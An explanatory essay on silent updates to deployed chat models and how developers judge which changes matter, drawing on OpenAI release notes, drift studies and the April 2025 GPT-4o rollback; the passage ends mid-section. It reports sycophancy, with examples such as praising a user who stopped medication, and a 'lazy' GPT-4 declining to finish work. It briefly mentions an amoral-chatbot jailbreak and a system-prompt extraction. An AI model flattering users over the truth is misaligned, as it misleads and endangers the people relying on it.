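# Unannounced behavior changes in deployed chat models, and how developers decide which changes matter

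## What changes when a deployed chat model is updated

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Companies keep changing these models after release, often under the same product name, so the same question may get a noticeably different answer in June than it did in March. Many of the changes add an ability or tidy up the writing. A few alter which of two conflicting aims takes priority, such as pleasing users or telling them the truth. In April 2025, for example, an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

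Before a company releases an update, someone there has to judge how big a change it is. That judgment is easier to understand if you know what an update can change.

### Where the behavior comes from

Most of a chat model's behavior comes from training. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The resulting network can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. The second stage, post-training, trains it to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this stage. In the first, the network learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the network writes its own responses and a set of reward signals scores them. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers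 that determine its output, so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely.

Reward signals can score almost anything. OpenAI's cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. How much each signal counts also affects the model's behavior, so a company can change that behavior without writing a new rule, by making one signal count more and another less.

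Post-training continues after release. OpenAI repeats it for its ongoing improvements to the models in ChatGPT, which it calls mainline updates. In the year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Such an update often includes many small adjustments. OpenAI tests each one separately, then combines them into a single model and evaluates the result.

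### The layers of a deployed system

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes after release into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (everything the provider adds around the model) and a surface layer (differences between ways of accessing the model, such as the chat app and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to ChatGPT's models, includes examples of most of these.

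OpenAI changed GPT-5 Instant's weights in October 2025 by training the model to recognize signs of emotional distress more accurately and to point people to crisis resources.

The same note also covered routing, the software that selects which model answers each message. OpenAI had been sending the sensitive parts of some conversations to slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, but now sent them to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. A person in distress could therefore get a different kind of answer because a model had changed or because a different model was answering.

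A developer can change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, without retraining the model. In January 2026 OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. That month the company also reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it replies, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

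Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen messages or answers and can block them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service hosts the same GPT-5 models as OpenAI but applies a content filter by default. Abraham and Bucknall report that OpenAI's own API has no such default filter. The behavior therefore differs even if the weights are identical. A provider that turned on such a filter after deployment would change its service's behavior in the same way.

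An update can also change which version of a model a name refers to. A snapshot is one fixed version, usually with a date in its label. An alias is a name that the provider can point at different versions over time. In March 2025 OpenAI moved the alias chatgpt-4o-latest to a new snapshot and promised a dated version "in the coming weeks". Software that called the alias began to receive answers from the new snapshot without any change to its own code, while software that called a dated snapshot kept using the same version.

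Changes in a model's behavior look much the same from outside, whatever their cause. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that a shift could come from new weights, a modified safety policy, a change in the servers or randomness, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries. Providers rarely publish enough for an outsider to identify the cause.

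### When a change of tone is a change of values

Because a chat model's answers vary randomly, one strange answer proves little. An update can make lasting changes to a model's dispositions, which are its stable tendencies to respond in certain ways across many conversations. Dispositions include trivial habits, such as frequent use of bullet points. A value change is a narrower kind of change, in which the model shifts what it tends to favor when considerations conflict, whether or not anyone intended the shift. The term implies nothing about whether a model has wishes or feelings.

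Suppose a woman writes that she is leaving her job to put her savings into an ice-cream shop, in a town where two such shops have just closed, and asks the model to tell her that the plan is brilliant. One version of the model replies curtly that, on her figures, the money runs out by winter. Another admires her nerve first and then gives her the same warning, so only the tone is different. A third admires her nerve and tells her to go for it. Only the third drops the warning to keep her happy, though someone skimming the answers might group it with the second because both are friendly. If a model starts regularly dropping such warnings to please users after an update, its values have changed in the sense just given. This particular change is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests.

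Approving the ice-cream shop would be just as sycophantic in a cool, measured tone. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates the difference between warmth and sycophancy with two sample answers to a user who believes that newscasters can read his thoughts. Both answers are gentle and acknowledge how striking the link seems to him. The approved one then asks whether there were times when the newscasters did not mention what he was thinking, while the disapproved one tells him that his belief makes perfect sense.

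Reinforcement learning can produce such a shift without anyone deciding on it. In an invented example, a frank answer to the woman with the shop scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average with 70% of the weight on accuracy, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.48. With only 30% on accuracy, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.62. The order flips at 40%. Real training uses more signals and changes probabilities gradually, but an engineer who meant only to take user feedback more seriously could similarly end up with a model that withholds bad news.

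Many style changes carry no such risk. In January 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-4o had begun to use emoji a bit more enthusiastically, and in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer answers that were overly long or heavy with bullet points. Neither change seems likely to harm the woman with the shop. The risk is harder to judge for a change announced in March 2026, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would cut unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI presented this as a matter of tone, relevance and conversational flow, but whether a caveat is unnecessary depends on the question. In the woman's case the caveat is the most useful part of the answer, and it is unclear from the note alone whether the new version would still include it.

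OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) grouped tone, personality and response length under "model behavior". Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a related distinction between two kinds of default. Tone and style may adapt to hints from the user, but truthfulness and objectivity may give way only to an explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift". That rule governs changes a user makes within a conversation. But OpenAI's reason for it, that an explicit request keeps the change visible, would seem to apply at least as strongly to changes the company makes.

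### The document, the behavior and the notice

It is easy to run together what a developer's document asks of a model, what the model does, and what users hear about it.

The Model Spec belongs to the first of these. OpenAI calls it a target and usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior. Models fall short of it when training hasn't caught up with a revision, accidentally teaches them something contrary to the spec, cannot cover every situation, or generalizes to new situations in unexpected ways. OpenAI treats accidental contradictions as serious bugs.

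In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec. They used 596 short test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer from 1 to 7, counting 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5.3 Instant 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, scored highest at 89%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they weighted all prompts equally regardless of importance and judged older models partly by rules OpenAI wrote later. Still, the newer models failed on more than one in ten prompts, even though these were everyday prompts that weren't designed to trick them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their own providers' published specifications, also reports significant gaps.

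So a company can change the document or the model without changing the other. OpenAI also says its Spec covers the model and not the entire product, so features such as memory, monitoring and policy enforcement fall outside it. The Spec does include one commitment about the system prompt, which is that OpenAI will never intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT, but this doesn't cover accidental effects.

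### Intended or not, announced or not

Two questions about a change in behavior, whether the developer meant it and whether the developer told anyone, give four combinations.

| | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A provider makes its model more conversational and posts a note about it | A provider rewrites its system prompt, or points an alias at a new snapshot, and posts nothing |
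| **Unintended** | A provider finds a side effect and reports it | A side effect or a server fault alters answers, and the provider has not noticed or has not reported it |

Both questions are about the change in behavior, not the update itself. OpenAI made the April 2025 update deliberately but did not intend the flattery that resulted. A change can also move from one cell to another. When OpenAI cut reasoning times on January 10, 2026, it also lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake. Its only release note about this is dated February 4, when it restored the setting. As far as the release notes show, the mistake was unintended and unannounced (the bottom right cell) for 25 days before it moved to the left. The deliberate cuts also went unmentioned until that note.

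Announcements vary in how much they disclose, although the grid treats announcement as a yes-or-no matter. In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had updated GPT-4o mini and listed which users would get the update, but did not describe what was different. In an August 2024 note on GPT-4o, OpenAI opened with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said that users tended to prefer the new version. It also said that it did not yet know how to describe such differences in detail, so part of the vagueness may be ignorance. OpenAI gave more detail in a June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode, which also warned users about drawbacks, including unexpected variations in pitch and stray sounds resembling advertisements.

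According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of Claude's core system prompt for current models. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models keep the text of system messages private by default.

A "silent update" is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behavior without a public notice tying it to a specific version and date, a definition that combines two formulations from Abraham and Bucknall. Read strictly, it includes changes announced only in vague terms. The November 2024 notice gives a date and a product name but doesn't identify a snapshot, so that update counts as silent if it materially changed the model's behavior.

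### Materiality

A change is material if it is important enough to require review, approval or disclosure. Lawyers and accountants use the word in much the same way. Engineers cannot determine materiality by inspecting the model's weights. Somebody decides it for every update, even if only by treating the update as routine.

A developer's decision about which changes matter affects how much testing an update gets. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran some checks on every candidate model and reserved others for particular launches. It tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, when a model might be at the frontier of capability. It used red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, for frontier models and risky new products.

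Who must approve an update also depends on what is being changed. Changes to the text of the Model Spec go to what OpenAI calls a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders, from research to legal. The release note for the reasoning-time cuts of early 2026 cites user preference and testing but names no approver. A change to one sentence of the Model Spec may therefore get a wider review than a change to a setting that affects millions of people the same day, though the reasoning-time cuts may also have had a wide review that the note doesn't mention.

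OpenAI told users less about smaller updates. It reserved system cards, its public reports on safety testing, for "big new launches", while smaller updates got a line in the release notes or less. Notice of changes to the Model Spec is also uneven. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every revision. Its release note for the August 2026 revision mentions new guidance on how models should handle false premises, which bears directly on truthfulness, in the same short paragraph as "copy edits".

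A developer has to classify an update before deciding how thoroughly to test it, but only testing can show how the update changes the model's dispositions. If the developer wrongly classifies an update as minor, it may never run the tests that would reveal the mistake. Developers therefore tend to classify updates by features they can see in advance, such as whether the model is new, whether it is more capable, or whether the product around it is risky. A retrained model with the same name and similar abilities looks minor by all of these criteria, even though it may have stopped telling users, for example, that their money will run out by winter.

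## 2023 to March 2025: users and researchers notice unexplained changes

In June 2023, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for the first time. Its June 13 announcement to developers, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), was mostly about lower prices, longer inputs and a feature that lets a model call other software. The model names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were due to switch to the new versions two weeks later.

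Developers began complaining within a day. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) describes two popular threads on OpenAI's developer forum. In one, a developer reported that the new GPT-3.5 was significantly worse in French and asked OpenAI, in capitals, to keep the old version. In the other, a developer asked whether OpenAI had made GPT-3.5 "more stupid".

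Complaints like these are weak evidence, because people who use a model every day get better at noticing its mistakes, so it can seem to get worse even if it hasn't changed. But OpenAI kept both the March and June snapshots available, so anyone could ask both the same questions.

### The same questions to two snapshots

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with eight sets of questions. They kept the default system prompt and set the models to answer with little randomness. The table gives the results from their revised paper for seven of the sets. On the eighth, which consisted of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points.

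| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (correct) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (correct) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 21% | 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion survey (answered) | 97.6% | 22.1% | up 2 points, to almost all |
| Programming problems (code works as delivered) | 52% | 10% | 22% to 2% |
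| Questions needing several sources (exact answer) | 1.2% | 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam (correct) | 86.6% | 82.4% | down 0.8 points |

The two models' performance often moved in opposite directions, and each got better at some tasks and worse at others. Average scores also hide some changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

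In both the prime number and happy number tasks, the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1.) On the prime numbers, GPT-4 wrote an average of about 638 characters of working in March but only about four characters in June, enough for a yes or no. Asking for steps raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made almost no difference in June.

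The fall in working code had a more trivial cause. Chen and colleagues asked for code only and submitted the unedited answers to a website that runs and tests code. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. With the extra text removed, the success rate rose from 52% in March (26 of 50 problems) to 70% in June (35 of 50). GPT-4 had become better at the task, but a company whose software ran the answers directly would have seen most of them fail.

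Two of the tests come closer to measuring values. One used 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly, such as how to make money by breaking the law. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June than in March, and when it refused, it gave a short apology instead of a paragraph of explanation. It was also harder to trick when Chen and colleagues wrapped the questions in a story that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. The March version answered 78% of these and the June version 31%. They thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer.

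Chen and colleagues also asked both models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. In March, GPT-4 picked an answer almost every time. In June it mostly declined, in one case saying that the question was "subjective" and that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its answers changed between the two snapshots. To find out how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

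Chen and colleagues suspected that many of these shifts occurred partly because GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. They tested this with simple instructions unrelated to any particular subject. When told to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to the sensitive questions, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It also had more trouble with combined instructions. It could still remove quotation marks about as well as before, but its accuracy dropped by 24% when the prompt also asked for a comma after each word.

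This explanation fits the number tasks and the code well, but it doesn't fit every result. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March on the questions needing several sources partly because it ignored the format that the surrounding software required, even in a case where it had found the right answer. The drop from 99.5% to 0.5% also reflects a much smaller change than the percentages suggest. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the word inside them, which would be enough to break a program that expects lower case.

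### Lost ability or changed behavior

The first version of the paper, released in July 2023, had a starker result. It tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a test using only primes cannot distinguish a model that checks each number from one that always answers yes. They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that both were guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They also objected that the first paper had not checked whether GPT-4's code was correct after the extra text was removed.

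The revised paper partly addresses both points by including the corrected code scores and mixing 500 composites in with the primes. On this mixture, the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. The March version did better than their account would suggest, probably because the composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random, so many were even or ended in 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March version could recognize the easy composites, but it is less clear whether it could do more, because in some answers it listed the divisors to try and then gave a result without dividing by any of them.

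Narayanan and Kapoor objected more broadly that the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its abilities mainly in the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat for an update, while post-training affects whether it uses an ability in response to a given prompt. Matei Zaharia, one of Chen's co-authors, confirmed that the team wasn't claiming OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 on purpose.

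This criticism seems right about the math and the code, but it is little reassurance about values, because a change in values is itself a change in behavior. A model that encourages the woman with the ice-cream shop may be able to work out that her money runs out by winter, and might do so if she asked for a cash-flow table, yet still not warn her. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that changed behavior can hurt users as much as lost ability, since carefully tuned prompts and software may stop working.

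The results on sensitive questions and opinions are therefore the most relevant here, though they drew less attention than the results on prime numbers. GPT-4 had shifted toward caution at the expense of answering. That may well have been an improvement, at least for requests to help break the law. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI meant the model to stop answering three-quarters of an opinion poll, and the June announcement did not mention the subject.

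OpenAI added a longer explanation on July 20. The company said it was trying to improve refusal behavior, among other things, in new versions, but conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". For that reason, it let developers pin a dated snapshot, which it promised not to change. It also moved the end of support for the March snapshots from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest. The same day, software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that he doubted GPT-4 had declined at all, but that the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

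### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as more capable than GPT-4 and sold to developers at a third to a half of GPT-4's price. By the end of the month users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that when Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, it suggested that he try another tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples and told him he could use them as a template.

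OpenAI replied on December 8 from ChatGPT's account on X, saying that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix (reproduced in Dataconomy, 2023). This did not rule out that the November 11 version was lazier than the one before, or that the cause was outside the model. Two OpenAI employees had already said publicly that a known software bug explained some of the complaints.

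Matsakis noted another possible explanation, that shorter answers would save OpenAI money, but found no evidence of a deliberate policy. A developer named Rob Lynch reported that the model wrote less when given a date in December than when given one in May. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* put the difference at about 5%. People half-jokingly suggested that the model had learned from human writing to slow down before the holidays. Nobody proved this, and a 5% difference would hardly explain a refusal to list some dates.

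In follow-up posts that December, OpenAI wrote that training chat models is not a "clean industrial process" but an "artisanal, multi-person effort", which it contrasted with updating a website (The Decoder, *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*). It said that only some prompts might have got worse, and that both customers and employees might take a long time to notice. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) quoted another of these posts and attributed it to OpenAI's chief executive. According to that post, separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, refusals and "even political bias".

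If that is right, retraining alone may change a model's dispositions, even when the developer uses the same data and intends no change. Developers therefore have a reason to check every retrained model for such shifts, including those that look like routine maintenance. OpenAI said that it tested new models thoroughly, with offline evaluations and with A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new version. It used the results to decide whether a model was an improvement "for real users". This procedure would catch a model that users disliked, but would be much less likely to catch one that had become more politically slanted in a way its users enjoyed.

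On February 4, 2024, Altman announced an update on X and said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy". OpenAI had acknowledged an unintended change in behavior and had apparently fixed it, but the public did not learn what caused the change or how large it was.

### GPT-4o and its release notes

The same pattern continued with the next model, GPT-4o, but updates were more frequent. OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and by March 2025 it had published five release notes with headings that described updates or improvements to the model. The notes differ a good deal in what they cover.

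| Date of note | Abilities | Manner of answering |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Nothing specific | Users "tend to prefer" the new version |
| September 3, 2024 | Uploaded files, saving memories | Nothing specific |
| November 20, 2024 | Uploaded files | More natural writing, better suited to its audience |
| January 29, 2025 | Newer knowledge, images, math, science, code | More emoji |
| March 27, 2025 | Code, detailed instructions, requested formats | Better grasp of what users imply, slightly more concise, fewer emoji |

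In May 2025, OpenAI said it had made five major updates to personality and helpfulness, but it did not list them, and it is unclear whether they include the April 2025 update. If they don't, the count matches the table, but that means it includes September's update, whose note covers only files and memory. Either way, OpenAI announced several updates mainly as gains in ability and later described them as personality changes. It did not name a drawback in any of the five notes, or say whether the new version agreed with users more often than the old one.

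OpenAI released the August update to ChatGPT without announcing it first. A journalist at Tom's Guide wrote that ChatGPT's answers felt different and faster, and suspected a secret update. Tom's Guide's *I called it!* recounts that OpenAI confirmed the new model on X about a week after it went live, saying "we think you'll like it". Sources at the company told VentureBeat that the update drew on user feedback. Users also came up with their own explanations. Digital Trends' *There's something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) reports that one user guessed the model had a new way of reasoning in several steps, which an OpenAI spokesperson denied.

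In its August 2024 release note, OpenAI called measuring and communicating changes in model behavior "an ongoing area of research in itself". The Decoder paraphrased this at the time as a lack of advanced research into methods, a slightly stronger claim. In April 2025 The Decoder repeated the point alongside the "artisanal" remark without dating either, though OpenAI had made them eight months apart. Together, the two remarks imply that training can change a model's character by accident and that OpenAI had trouble describing the result. Methods for detecting such changes have since improved, but in August 2024 OpenAI's main public evidence for the new version was that people preferred it.

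The January and March notes were longer. In January OpenAI named five academic benchmarks on which GPT-4o had improved but gave no scores. The March notes first appeared as a post on X with four short points, the last being "Fewer emojis". In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) found it frustrating that such a significant upgrade had release notes "limited to a single tweet". He also warned developers against building on the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, because it tended to change without warning.

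In its fuller note of the same date, under the heading "Fuzzy" improvements, OpenAI reported that early testers thought the model better understood the intent behind their prompts, and added that it was curious whether users would agree. Reactions differed in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum. One user welcomed the update, saying January's version had been terrible at code and at following instructions. Another had been writing a story with ChatGPT, found everything changed the next day, and asked whether it was possible to go back.

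Both may have described their own experience accurately, but they could learn little more from the notes. Between January and March, OpenAI documented GPT-4o's use of emoji more consistently than any other aspect of its manner.

### New names and familiar ones

Two days after the January update, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI reported in the release note that expert evaluators preferred o3-mini's answers to those of an earlier small model, o1-mini, 56% of the time. In February, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as a research preview, partly to learn the model's strengths and limitations from how people used it. OpenAI gave newly named models like these a launch and, if the launch was big enough, a system card, but it described updates to GPT-4o in notes that ranged from two sentences to a page.

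OpenAI came close to stating this rule in August 2024, when it stressed that the update was "not a new frontier-class model". For some purposes that was the right thing to tell people. A model with no new abilities is unlikely to help someone build a weapon much more than the previous one did, and a full safety report every two or three months on changes to tone and file handling would take a lot of work for little benefit.

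But that reasoning doesn't cover dispositions. In 2023, OpenAI had said that separate training runs could differ in refusals and political bias, and each major GPT-4o update involved new post-training. OpenAI did not mention refusals or political bias in its five notes on those updates.

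## April 2025: the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

Four weeks after the March update, OpenAI began releasing another version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. By Monday the company was removing it from ChatGPT because users had found that it praised almost anything they told it.

### From release to rollback

On Friday Altman announced on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that day that OpenAI gave no benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, and that it had not yet posted a list of changes. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, called the new version "super engaging" and said the company had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line so quickly.

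Complaints began almost at once. By Saturday, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for gushing over someone) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users kept posting examples through the weekend. On Sunday, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought some parts of it were very good.

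Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. McLaughlin said on Monday that OpenAI had launched the update with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the old and new texts, which a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". As of April 30, OpenAI had not confirmed that removing this line was part of the fix.

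OpenAI started a full rollback on Monday, April 28. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the older version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday. OpenAI also published a short explanation that day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on Friday, May 2.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, names a snapshot from November 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company replaced a version its staff called HH with the earlier one from late March, called GG. The Times account is more likely to be right, because OpenAI said it had returned to the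 previous version, and the March update came immediately before April's.

### What OpenAI told users

OpenAI later wrote that it had expected a "fairly subtle update" and so "didn't proactively announce it". That slightly understates what it disclosed. The chief executive had announced the update on X the day the rollout finished, and the release notes had an entry dated April 25.

The first of that entry's three sentences covers when the model saves memories and how well it solves problems in science and math. In the second, OpenAI mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds", which made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". In the third, OpenAI hopes users will agree the model feels more intuitive. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) complained that neither Altman nor the notes explained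 how OpenAI had improved the model or why.

OpenAI announced the update without saying that the model would agree with people more. Like the November 2024 note, the entry doesn't identify a snapshot, and its description of the change in manner would fit almost any update. By the strict definition this was a silent update, even though anyone who followed Altman on X knew that something had changed.

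The gap is partly understandable, since OpenAI can't announce a side effect it doesn't know about. But some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off, and Altman knew about the flattery by Saturday, April 26. For the next three days, he and his employees acknowledged the problem only from their own X accounts. The release notes first mentioned sycophancy on Tuesday, April 29, in the entry that reported the rollback.

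### How changes that look good alone can fail together

In its May 2 post, OpenAI gave an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought each might have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

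In the ice-cream shop example, the flattering reply overtook the frank one once user feedback counted for enough. Several small changes can add up to the same result, as another set of invented numbers shows. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of *w* and the primary reward has the rest, the totals are:

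- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply wins once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.2, that is, once *w* exceeds about 0.29. Suppose the weight on feedback starts at zero and three teams each propose a change that adds 0.12 to it.

| Changes in the model | Weight on feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
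| Any one | 0.12 | 0.752 | 0.636 |
| Any two | 0.24 | 0.704 | 0.672 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.656 | 0.708 |

Each team tests its own change, sees that the candid reply still wins, and reports no problem. Testing any two changes together would also find no problem, because the candid reply loses only when all three are combined. Each change cuts the candid reply's lead by 0.084, and the lead was only 0.2 to begin with. A developer could work out from the size of the lead that three such changes would be too many, but not from pass-or-fail results alone.

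Adding a feedback signal reduces the influence of the others more or less by definition, but OpenAI didn't explain how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward. It said only that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also didn't say what its primary reward signal measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. That agrees with the April 29 post, where OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

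Neither of OpenAI's posts lists the system prompt as a cause, although McLaughlin had blamed it on Monday. The two explanations are compatible, since an instruction to match the user's vibe would probably have a stronger effect on a model that had already learned to agree. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a new prompt can't remove sycophancy that training has put into a model's weights. He seems to have been at least partly right, because OpenAI replaced the model even though, by its own account, the Sunday prompt change had dealt with much of the problem.

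### What ChatGPT told people

Users shared many funny replies. Willison's favorite, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was to a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the title of the user's post, told him to put $30,000 into it. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. CNN (2025) reports that ChatGPT assured him this wasn't wrong, just revealing. A third asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145.

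Other replies could have hurt someone. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you," and added that it honored their journey. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) reports that OpenAI declined to comment on that reply when the BBC asked. VentureBeat (2025) reproduced a message from someone who claimed to have stopped medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the writer for taking control of their life. Bloomberg found that when a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

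Screenshots like these show that the model could give such replies, but not how often it did. People post the most outrageous replies, and several of these users were deliberately testing the model. When an editor at The Verge entered the message about the radio signals, GPT-4o gave a more measured answer, possibly because its answers vary randomly or because OpenAI had already changed the prompt.

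OpenAI's own description of the problem, which doesn't depend on screenshots, goes well beyond flattery. The company said the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It also admitted it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Not all of them would have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it, but if one in 100,000 had received a reply like the one about medication, that would be 5,000 people.

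The update is harder to connect to specific injuries. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They describe these harms as continuing through the spring and summer of 2025, so an update that lasted less than a week can't explain most of them. The cases may be better evidence about the versions before and after it.

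### What sycophantic answers do to people's judgment

Because OpenAI withdrew the April version so quickly, researchers have studied the effects of sycophancy with other models. That weekend, a Reddit user described a situation close to what they later tested. The user said ChatGPT used to give good advice to a friend with relationship problems, but now agreed with every negative thought and told the friend to break up.

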